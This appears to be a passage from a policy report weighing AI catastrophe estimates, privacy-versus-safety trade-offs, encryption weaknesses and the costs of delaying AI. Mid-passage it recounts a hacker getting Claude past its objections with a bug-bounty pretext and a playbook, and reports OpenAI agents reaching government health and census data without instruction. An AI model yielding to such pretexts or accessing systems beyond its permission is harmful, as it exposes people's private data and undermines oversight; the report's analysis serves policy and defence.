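They add that a good record on everyday questions doesn't prove skill at estimating tiny probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.01% chance. Even if the first forecaster is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens (0.99^100), in which case the second forecaster will look slightly more accurate. Forecasters rarely get even 100 comparable questions about rare disasters, so they have little reason to work out whether the answer is 1% or 0.01%.

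Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is a strong one against basing a ban on an estimate of the likelihood of extinction. It is weaker against estimates for smaller catastrophes, because insurers and security agencies have records of cyberattacks and understand quite well how an attack on a power company spreads. The argument also doesn't show that the risk is low, so it gives officials no reason to treat the risk as zero.

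### How Britain scores a national risk

Governments already rank dangers they can't measure precisely. In July 2026 the UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, in which officials assess the most serious risks facing the country. The register covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios but omits some highly sensitive ones.

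For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, after leaving out highly unlikely extremes. They score its impact from 1 to 5 and place its likelihood in one of five bands:

| Band | Chance of the scenario |
|---|---|
| 5 | more than 25% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
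| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 1 | less than 0.2% |

For example, a pandemic in which an unknown pathogen makes half the population ill has the top impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%.

The bands suit officials who know roughly how likely something is but can't defend an exact figure. They are least informative about the rarest disasters, because the bottom band has no lower limit. A scenario with a 1-in-600 chance gets the same score as one with a 1-in-a-million chance. If each would cost £100 billion, the expected loss is about £167 million for the first and £100,000 for the second.

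Officials estimate the chance of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but of malicious attacks over only two, because attackers' methods change quickly. A danger with a 2.5% chance each year has about a 4.9% chance over two years and an 11.9% chance over five, so it would be in band 3 as an attack but band 4 as an accident. An AI system that escaped its developer's control without anyone intending it would not clearly fit either category.

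The government mostly leaves AI off this grid. It treats AI's evolving impact as a "chronic" risk, one that, like climate change, gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life over many years. Officials assess these risks differently, in the Chronic Risks Analysis. They must also show how chronic risks make sudden emergencies worse. According to the guide, for example, AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. A separate departmental register does include loss of control over AI.

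This division works well for gradual job losses or growing dependence on AI. It works less well for an AI system that shuts down hospitals over a weekend, because officials may discuss AI as a long-term trend while the register lists the emergency as an ordinary cyberattack. They could avoid this by writing a reasonable worst case for a sudden loss of control and giving it a likelihood band, even a wide one. The expert survey's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks would put that risk in the same band as the pandemic, but officials shouldn't use the figure directly, since the survey asked about harm anywhere in the world and the register covers harm to Britain.

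### What cyber and biology tests add

Tests of AI models provide evidence that doesn't depend on opinions about the future. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. AISI had secured the network and planted no way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

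The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results show that the models can do the technical work of a serious attack, but not how often an attack would succeed against a company whose staff were watching for it.

The best evidence on biology points the other way, though it is older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Their tasks collectively resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

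The result is reassuring but not conclusive. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models were well over a year old by December 2026, and the trial did not measure how much AI helps trained biologists.

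Neither test measures the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how likely an attack is to be attempted and how many people a successful one would kill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 5% chance that a capable group attempts a biological attack, a 2% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 10% chance that a successful attack kills more than a million people. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then 1 in 10,000 (0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1). If a test showed that AI raises the chance of success to 20%, the risk would rise to 1 in 1,000. But if the chance of an attempt were 0.5% instead of 5%, the risk would be 1 in 10,000 even with AI's help.

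Officials can use a good test to measure how much a risk has changed even when they don't know its size, and that may be enough for some decisions. A regulator who sees the chance of success rise tenfold has a reason to ask for stronger safeguards, just as a doctor may treat a rapidly growing tumour before she can predict exactly what it will do.

Passing a safety test is limited evidence of safety because tests can miss rare failures. If a model completes 1,000 test runs without trying to escape its controls, testers can be about 95% confident that it would try in fewer than 0.3% of similar runs. If people use it a million times a day, it could still try up to 3,000 times a day. Testers would need far more runs to rule out rare failures, and the runs would have to resemble real use.

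### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Estimates can also fail because nobody thought of the disaster. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy that combines scenario writing with the methods insurers use to price rare events. One group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including what causes them and what might stop them. Insurance underwriters then estimate how often each would happen and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results into a distribution of losses. The method is meant to help governments think about the risk, even if no insurance is ever sold.

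Suppose the writers produce three scenarios and the underwriters price them as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack stops bank payments for a week | 1 in 50 | $20 billion | $400 million |
| Attack disables hospital software for a month | 1 in 100 | $40 billion | $400 million |
| AI system spreads through cloud services | 1 in 1,000 | $500 billion | $500 million |

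The expected loss is 1.3 billion dollars a year, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing more than 100 billion. Then a writer thinks of a fourth scenario, in which a flaw in one popular model disables several industries at once. The underwriters give it a yearly chance of 1 in 500 and a loss of 300 billion. The expected loss rises to 1.9 billion and the chance of losing more than 100 billion roughly triples, because the earlier calculation treated the new scenario's probability as zero.

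Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently of each other, which should stop a vivid story from getting a high probability just because its author believes in it. Underwriters are also used to asking practical questions, such as how long repairs would take and whether two losses would have the same cause.

Underwriters have no history of AI catastrophes to work from, so their estimates would be judgments. The total estimated risk could also keep growing as writers produced more scenarios, particularly if several described the same disaster in different words. And underwriters have less reason to be accurate when they aren't risking money. A government might reduce that last problem by asking several teams to assess the same scenarios without seeing each other's answers. If one team says 1 in 50 and another says 1 in 50,000, officials at least know which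 scenario's estimate to investigate.

### Evidence that would narrow the disagreement

For cyberattacks, useful evidence could arrive fairly soon. AISI or another body could test models against networks with active defenders and normal safeguards, and compare the results with real attacks. If models succeed in tests but serious attacks remain rare, either defenders are stopping them or few people are attempting them, and investigators could find out which. For biology, researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with current models, more participants and some trained scientists.

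Records of smaller harms would help to check the experts' estimates. Participants in the 2026 survey also gave probabilities for smaller harms, such as an incident that kills fewer than 100 people or costs between 1 million and 100 million dollars. A government that recorded AI incidents on the same scale could see well before 2030 whether those harms were as common as the experts had expected. If the experts had greatly overestimated them, officials would have a reason to discount the estimates for catastrophe too. Accurate estimates of small harms would be less informative, because a record of ordinary incidents may not show whether the distribution of harms has a fat tail.

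Agreement about extinction is much further away. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their two groups, whose estimates were about 20 percentage points apart, which discoveries before 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent evaluators that an AI system could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected that learning whether evaluators had found this by 2030 would narrow the gap by only about one point.

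## Do privacy protection and catastrophe prevention compete?

Some measures that help prevent an AI catastrophe also protect privacy, and officials weighing these can worry less about the odds of a catastrophe. But the two aims may compete for attention and money. Preventing a disaster may also mean watching people, and investigating an attack may mean keeping records that privacy law requires organisations to delete.

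### Attention, money and staff

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, quotes the editorial and argues against it. The editorial's complaint assumes that people who hear about extinction risks will care less about bias, fraud or surveillance.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control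 group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's risks.

People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not become consistently less worried about present harms. In the second experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple hypotheses. The drop did not reappear in the June experiment, the largest of the three. Participants in June also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

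This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction theory, but weak evidence about agency budgets. Participants rated each worry separately and could rate both highly, whereas a ministry can't spend the same money on both risks. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage and lobbying, and the participants were members of the public who don't set budgets.

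Officials may respond more to events than to stories. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, some of them very senior, in 2019 and 2020. Several thought that governments would improve their defences only after a sizeable disaster. If so, vivid warnings about extinction may shift less money than the critics fear.

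There is little direct evidence on spending, and nobody appears to have compared the staff and budgets of privacy regulators before and after governments began to pay for work on catastrophic AI risk. In Britain, organisations that handle personal data pay a fee that covers most of the privacy regulator's work, while taxpayers fund AISI, so cutting one's budget would not automatically help the other. Competition for staff is more likely. Irish public bodies told NCSC-IE that they struggle to find people who can manage AI's security risks.

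Both aims may lose funding to more routine projects. According to a 2025 government review cited by POST, British funding decisions typically favoured programmes with short-term, predictable returns, often at the expense of resilience and security. In 2024, 28% of the public sector's IT was "risky legacy" technology, old systems that are hard to update and easy to attack. Replacing it would protect both personal data and essential services.

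### Bostrom's argument for surveillance

The conflict over surveillance is harder to avoid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventions to balls that people draw from an urn and can never put back. Most so far have been good or mixed, but a future one might let almost anyone cause mass destruction. He asks what would have happened if people could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass.

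Suppose that only one person in 100 million, or about 82 people worldwide, would use such a weapon to destroy civilisation. If each has a 1% chance of succeeding in any year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56% (1 − 0.99^82). If the police stop nine out of ten of them, the yearly chance falls to about 8%, but the chance over ten years is still 56%. Threatening to punish people who expect to die anyway would achieve little, so governments would have to find nearly all of them in advance, in every country.

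According to Nathan and Hyams, Bostrom concludes that unknown threats from new technologies are a strong reason for a world government and unprecedented surveillance, and that milder measures would probably not be enough. He describes one form of this surveillance in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software checks the recordings for signs of weapon-making.

Civil libertarians can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that such a system would make people safer. Officials could use it to find every opponent, journalist and whistleblower, as well as every bomb-maker. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that permanent totalitarian rule is a catastrophic risk, and that a world government would increase it because there would be no free neighbouring countries to show people an alternative. If surveillance replaced a 1% yearly chance of destruction with a 1% yearly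 chance of permanent tyranny, people would also lose their privacy for certain, so the system would be worth having only if tyranny were much less bad than destruction. Bostrom accepts that despots could abuse the system.

Bostrom's argument also depends on a technology that nobody has found yet. A government worried about engineered viruses can monitor the companies that sell synthetic DNA, which is far less intrusive than monitoring billions of people. This works as long as attackers need something rare. Bostrom can reply that a future weapon might need only household materials, but the novices in the 2026 laboratory trial could not do much more with AI than without it. For now, his argument is a better reason to control dangerous materials than to monitor everybody.

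### Identity checks, scanning and reports

AI companies have narrower options, and governments could require them.

| Measure | Data it takes | What it might prevent | Limits that reduce the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for powerful models | Name, identity document, perhaps an employer or a face scan | A banned attacker coming back under a new name | Apply them only to dangerous abilities; have an outside firm confirm the result and delete the document |
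| Scanning conversations for weapons misuse | The text of every conversation, including those about health or legal trouble | Step-by-step help with a weapon | Scan by software, for a few narrow subjects, and store only what it flags |
| Reports to the police or government | A name, account details and part of a conversation | An attack that someone is preparing | Report only imminent threats of serious violence, after a senior person has checked; publish the number of reports |

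A chatbot's safeguards can pick up signs of misuse and still fail to prevent it. *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that an unknown hacker began using Anthropic's chatbot Claude to break into Mexican government networks in December 2025. The hacker pretended to be taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme in which organisations pay people to report security flaws. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs. The hacker then stopped arguing and gave it a detailed playbook, which got past the safeguards.

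Scanning is difficult here because breaking into a network looks much the same whether or not the owner has agreed to it. The hacker also asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for help. The security start-up that found the attack says ChatGPT gave advice, while OpenAI says its tools refused. Either way, neither AI company could see the whole attack in its own records.

Both companies banned the accounts. Without an identity check, a banned user can open another one. But this hacker was collecting the identities of government employees, and someone with enough stolen documents might pass the check. A company that kept copies of its users' passports would also give thieves a new target.

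Reports about people are the most intrusive measure, but many useful reports don't need to name anyone. California's incident reports, for example, cover what went wrong with a model. A government can require a lot of this information while collecting very little personal data.

Some privacy protections make monitoring impossible. POST describes "edge AI", which runs on a phone, a laptop or a machine in a power station instead of a distant server. This keeps personal data on the device and lets a facility keep working when an attack cuts its network, but it also prevents any company from scanning the conversation. Edge models are usually worse at large, complex tasks, which limits the danger today but may not for long.

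### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Rare dangers are hard to screen for, even with a very accurate test. Suppose a company has 100 million users and one in a million is dangerous. Its software catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Dangerous users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | about 100,000 |
| Missed or left alone | 1 | about 99.9 million |

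The software produces about 1,000 false alarms for each true one, so a flagged user has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If the company repeats the screen every month and the errors are independent, it will flag about 1.2 million harmless people in a year.

A second check by human reviewers helps. If they had the same error rates as the software and made their mistakes independently of it, they would pass on about 98 dangerous users and 100 harmless ones. In practice, a novelist or virology student whom the software misjudged may well be misjudged by the reviewers too. Reading 100,000 conversations for 15 minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 full-time staff for a year. A large AI company could easily afford that, but it would mean strangers reading the conversations of 100,000 innocent people.

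The right error rate depends on what happens after an alarm. If the model only declines to answer, a student loses a few minutes to a false alarm. A mistaken report to the police can do lasting damage. In 2021 Google's scan for child abuse images flagged a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, as Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* the following year.

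If each wrongful police visit did 5,000 dollars' worth of harm, investigating all 100,000 people would do 500 million dollars' worth. If a life is valued at 13 million dollars, the visits would have to save about 38 lives to be worthwhile. A cost-benefit analyst might accept that, because one engineered epidemic could kill far more people. Someone who thinks rights limit what governments may do, even to save lives, would refuse to send the police to 100,000 innocent people on those grounds.

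The 99% is also optimistic, because a careful attacker can reword a request until the software misses it, or use an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Scanning is therefore much easier to justify as a way to block answers on a few subjects than as a way to find criminals.

### How long to keep logs

Investigators need records of what an attacker did. Gambit Security, the Israeli start-up that discovered the Mexican attack, found the hacker's long conversations with Claude online and learned from them how the hacker had fooled the model. The attack began in December and lasted about a month, and Gambit published its findings on 25 February. If a company had deleted every conversation after 30 days and noticed nothing before then, it would probably have had little left to examine.

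Under the GDPR, organisations should keep personal data no longer than their purpose requires. Investigating attacks is a legitimate purpose, but it does not justify keeping everything for ever. In the invented example below, people have 100 million conversations with a model each day.

| Conversations kept for | Attacks discovered before the logs expire | Conversations in storage |
|---|---|---|
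| 30 days | 50% | 3 billion |
| 180 days | 90% | 18 billion |
| 2 years | 97% | 73 billion |

Keeping conversations for 180 days instead of 30 saves the evidence for 40 more attacks in every hundred and adds 15 billion stored conversations. Extending the period to two years saves it for only seven more and adds another 55 billion. A regulator could reasonably allow six months and ask for special reasons to keep conversations longer. The company could keep flagged conversations past that limit, and once it knew of an attack, it could preserve the relevant records and let the rest expire. Removing names from old logs would protect privacy less than it seems, since Lermen and colleagues showed that a language model can often identify people from what they write.

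Access logs record who opened or copied a file, and when, but need not include its contents. An agency with good access logs can tell people whether an intruder has seen their records, which the Social Security Administration could not do with certainty after the DOGE incidents. Keeping these logs for years usually protects privacy, although they can themselves reveal private information, such as which clinic looked up a patient.

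### Stolen government data

The Mexican attack was also an ordinary privacy disaster. Claims Journal reports Gambit's finding that the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the taxpayer figure presumably includes companies, duplicates or people who have died. Among the alleged victims, the national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco said that only federal networks were affected. Gambit had a commercial reason to attract attention, since it published its research on the day it announced 61 million dollars in funding, but Anthropic confirmed that someone had misused Claude.

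Gambit says the same hacker got into Monterrey's water utility. A thief looking for personal data there may use the same passwords and software flaws as a saboteur who wants to cut off the water, so better security would keep both out.

Similar thefts have followed. Spain's data protection agency has reported the country's first personal data breach by an AI agent, according to *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026). *ISS* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that attackers used agents against a North African government's technology authority, exposing more than 300,000 national identity records.

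In September, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked into a national healthcare database, according to *'Extreme concern' over first known AI hack of a government system* (CNN, 2026). *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that the model reached sensitive health and crime data without direct instruction. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes similar behaviour towards American agencies. When an agent opens people's health records against its developer's wishes, it violates their privacy and also provides an early warning of loss of control, so a privacy regulator and a catastrophe planner would both want to investigate.

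AI that can break into networks makes large databases more dangerous to hold. Suppose a ministry holds the records of 30 million people, and a theft would cost each of them $200, or $6 billion in total. If AI raises the yearly chance of a theft from 1% to 3%, the expected yearly loss rises from $60 million to $180 million. The ministry could reduce that to $120 million by deleting the records of 10 million people who no longer use the service.

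Separating systems, by contrast, does little to reduce the expected loss but makes the worst loss much less likely. If the ministry divides the remaining 20 million records among ten systems, and each has its own 3% chance of a theft, the expected loss is still $120 million (10 × 0.03 × $400 million), but the chance of losing all the records at once becomes tiny.

This is true only if the systems fail independently. If all ten run the same faulty software, or one administrator's password opens them all, a thief who gets into one can get into the rest. Gambit found evidence that the Mexican hacker had exploited at least 20 flaws, so patching quickly may matter as much as separation. The ministry's own AI agents also need limits. NCSC-IE warns that agents often have high-level access to databases and other tools, and that an attacker who hijacks one could take data and cause widespread disruption.

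The disruption can be serious even without a catastrophe. In June 2024, an attack on a supplier to Britain's National Health Service forced the service to postpone 10,152 appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to POST.

### Weaknesses in today's encryption

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. On 2 December 2026, America's National Security Agency and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had found ways to weaken some of the encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement with OpenAI three days later, Anthropic (2026) said that each company had made its discovery while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

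The companies told the government first and are withholding their methods. The findings do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to those standards several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

Encryption can have a weakness that attackers cannot yet exploit. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though they advised businesses to switch quickly. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that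 the discovery was new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

Waiting is still risky, because spies can copy encrypted data now and read it later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a release in which the NSA says adversaries are already doing this. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for how much time an organisation has. Let *x* be the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* the years it needs to switch to new encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the old kind. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some of its data will be exposed.

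Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 30 years, and an enemy will be able to break its current encryption in 15. If the hospital switches to new encryption at the end of 2030, about four years from now, the last records it sends under the old system will be sensitive until 34 years from now but readable in 15. Switching within six months would protect another three and a half years' worth of records. It would not protect copies that spies have already taken, which is another reason to collect less data.

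The same upgrade also protects against sabotage. Organisations use related mathematics to prove who sent a message, so an attacker who could forge that proof might pass off malicious software as a genuine update for a power station. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse told journalists that its deadlines "aren't optional". About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, so most people will get the change through automatic updates.

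Privacy and security still conflict over how much to tell the public. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST, the civilian standards agency, has named no algorithms and that outside experts who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. The public must therefore rely mostly on the NSA, a spy agency that many cryptographers distrust. Publishing the methods would let independent experts judge the danger but also help anyone who wanted to use them. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on encryption, and these may wrongly flag honest mathematicians.

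Officials can start work without the details. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and has had a confidential briefing, advises people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, two of the most common kinds. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators of the most sensitive American networks to find and remove several unapproved methods, some of them widely used on websites, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, warns in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) that cryptography is developing faster than organisations are used to. A ministry that lists where it uses each kind of encryption, and practises replacing one, will be better prepared whichever kind fails next.

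## What do caution and delay cost?

Officials who hold back an AI system deprive people of any benefits it would have brought in the meantime, but if they approve it too early, they may discover a flaw only after it has done damage. Either mistake can lead to deaths, so officials need to compare the benefits lost during a delay with the danger the delay removes, though nobody has measured either for most AI rules.

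### A one-year delay in AI medicine

Suppose the most capable AI models would help doctors save 50,000 lives a year, and a government could delay the models for a year to make them safer. The government fears a disaster that would kill 100 million people. The delay would be worth the 50,000 lives lost only if it lowered the chance of that disaster by at least 0.05 percentage points (50,000 ÷ 100 million), or 1 in 2,000.

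The smaller the chance of disaster, the larger the share of it that a year of safety work must remove to make up for the lives lost to the delay. If the chance is 10%, the work must remove one two-hundredth of it. If the chance is 1%, it must remove one twentieth. If the chance is 0.01%, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the danger completely.

The example leaves out that medical benefits tend to grow. If AI saved 50,000 people in its first year, 100,000 in its second, and so on up to 500,000 a year, a one-year delay would mean 50,000 fewer people saved in each of the first ten years, or 500,000 in total. The example also leaves out that many patients are old and many medical tools don't need the most capable models, both of which might reduce the harm from delay.

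| Change to the example | Smallest reduction in risk that justifies the delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 points |
| Benefits grow to 500,000 lives a year | 0.5 points |
| Officials count years of life, 10 for each patient and 40 for each disaster victim | 0.0125 points |
| Only a fifth of the medical benefit needs the delayed models | 0.01 points |

The example also leaves out other disasters that AI might prevent. If the delayed models would have lowered the chance of an equally deadly pandemic by 0.03 points during the year, the delay has to lower the AI risk by 0.08 points to break even. A year's delay improves safety only if somebody uses it to find and fix problems, and developers in other countries may carry on regardless.

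### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. In his simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss of life from another year of AI is therefore worth 6% of a year's consumption (1% × 6), while the growth it brings is worth 10%, so society should go ahead. But as people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra income. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the loss equals the gain and society should stop.

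How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra income falls, which economists describe with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, so going from $20 million to $40 million is as good as going from $20,000 to $40,000. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Accepted chance of extinction |
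|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

This technical assumption can move the answer from 2% to one in three. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, another year of AI costs 12% of consumption, and society should not use AI at all under any of the three values. Jones admits that he made up both percentages to illustrate the trade-off.

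When γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, welfare is 6 for people today and would rise only to 7 with infinite wealth, so that gain would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of death. Ordinary growth would provide roughly half of that gain anyway, so in Jones's fuller model, where society takes the extinction risk all at once, the limit drops to 7%.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than higher incomes do, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra income does. If AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk with 10% growth and a γ of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%.

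Jones's 29% is the risk a society would accept if it had to choose between using AI now and never using it, so it isn't an argument against all delay. A short delay gives up much less. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI halved the death rate, waiting a year would mean about 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points, even in a society that would accept the 29% risk.

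Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. His model leaves out spending on safety. Houlden (2024) extended the model to cover pauses in *'The AI Dilemma'*. He later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is the better choice in some cases. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than Jones's figures suggest.

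*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises later work in which Jones estimated that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI. For the United States that is about 300 billion dollars a year, nearly as much as Shulman and Thornley's whole package against all catastrophes would cost over a decade. The paper also describes the opposing argument that faster progress can bring safety sooner. If people need advanced AI to work out how to control advanced AI, a delay also postpones the solution.

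### Acemoglu and Lensman on slow adoption

Economists usually worry that companies adopt new technology too slowly. Gans (2024) points out that calls for a pause imply companies would adopt AI too quickly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) worked out conditions under which slow adoption would be right.

In their model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will prove disastrous. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back. Schools that depend on chatbots, for instance, might be unable to remove them even after learning that pupils were worse off. The more powerful the technology has become by then, the greater the damage.

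Waiting lets society learn how likely a disaster is. In the paper's worked example, people start out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers their estimate slightly, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. An industry should switch to a new technology when the yearly gain from it exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it, so the least dangerous industries switch first.

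The example assumes that a disaster would cost an industry between one and five times its output, that half of the industries using the new technology could not go back to the old one, and that the old one improves by 2% a year. On these assumptions, society should take about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

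*Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Its potential damage also grows faster, and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay at the start loses only a small part of them. The abstract of the published version limits this finding to cases where the damage to society would be large.

Officials should not copy the 40 or 60 years into a policy. The new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one, so society loses almost nothing by waiting at first, and under the formula no industry should adopt even the faster-improving version for about nine years. A tool that already detects cancer much better than doctors would be worth adopting sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed no matter how few industries use the technology. If people discover problems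 mainly through use, a government that keeps AI out of every hospital will learn little about its problems there.

Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage they might do to others, and that the industries that could do the most harm may be among the first to adopt it. A government can improve on this by barring AI from the most dangerous industries until a set date and leaving the rest alone. For example, a shop could use AI to plan its deliveries now, while a power company would have to wait.

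### Option value

Waiting has what economists call option value because it keeps a choice open. This value is greater when the harm is irreversible and when people learn quickly. Unlike maximin, this reasoning depends on probabilities.

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to let an AI system run the power grid. A sound system would bring $20 billion in benefits, spread evenly over ten years. There is a 10% chance that the system has a hidden flaw, in which case it would bring no benefit and cause $100 billion in damage. Approving it now has an expected value of $8 billion (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100). If a year's delay were certain to reveal any flaw, a sound system would lose one year of benefits and a flawed one would never run, so waiting would have an expected value of $16.2 billion (0.9 × 18).

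| Situation | Approve now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible damage, tests find every flaw | $8 billion | $16.2 billion |
| Irreversible damage, tests find one flaw in ten | $8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| The operator can switch the system off after $10 billion of damage, tests find every flaw | $17 billion | $16.2 billion |

When the damage is irreversible, waiting is better if the tests would find at least 18% of flaws. The second row applies to a government that postpones a system without paying anyone to test it.

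Delaying AI systems to test them may teach governments less than officials would like. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe a lack of stable scientific consensus and call methods for anticipating misuse immature. This weakens the case for simply pausing and waiting, and strengthens the case for funding better tests, because each improvement makes any later delay more productive.

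### RAND on the unequal costs of error

RAND's 2026 study of AI forecasts considers a popular argument that governments should prepare soon for powerful AI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. As Sarma and colleagues lay out the reasoning, if such AI arrives in the early 2030s and officials are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous models without safeguards, and the failure will be obvious to everyone. The early spending on experts and testing will still have been useful if it arrives in 2050.

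Sarma and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on the argument for precaution, which, taken to extremes, can "justify almost any level of precautionary spending". They add that money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Badly designed rules favour large companies over start-ups and may hinder people using AI for defence. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

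If a disaster would cost 100 trillion dollars, a billion-dollar programme pays for itself by lowering the chance of disaster by 1 in 100,000. The programme's backers can always claim that much, and nobody can check. Backers of the next programme can make the same claim, and a government that funds a thousand of them will have spent a trillion dollars.

One partial defence is to add up the claimed risk reductions. A thousand reductions of 1 in 100,000 total one percentage point. If the government estimates the total risk at half a percentage point, at least half of the claimed reduction cannot be real. Officials can also ask what each programme would be worth if the disaster never came. Expert staff would still be useful, but nobody would have benefited from a banned product, so the argument from unequal costs is much stronger for hiring experts than for banning products.

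### State and European rules

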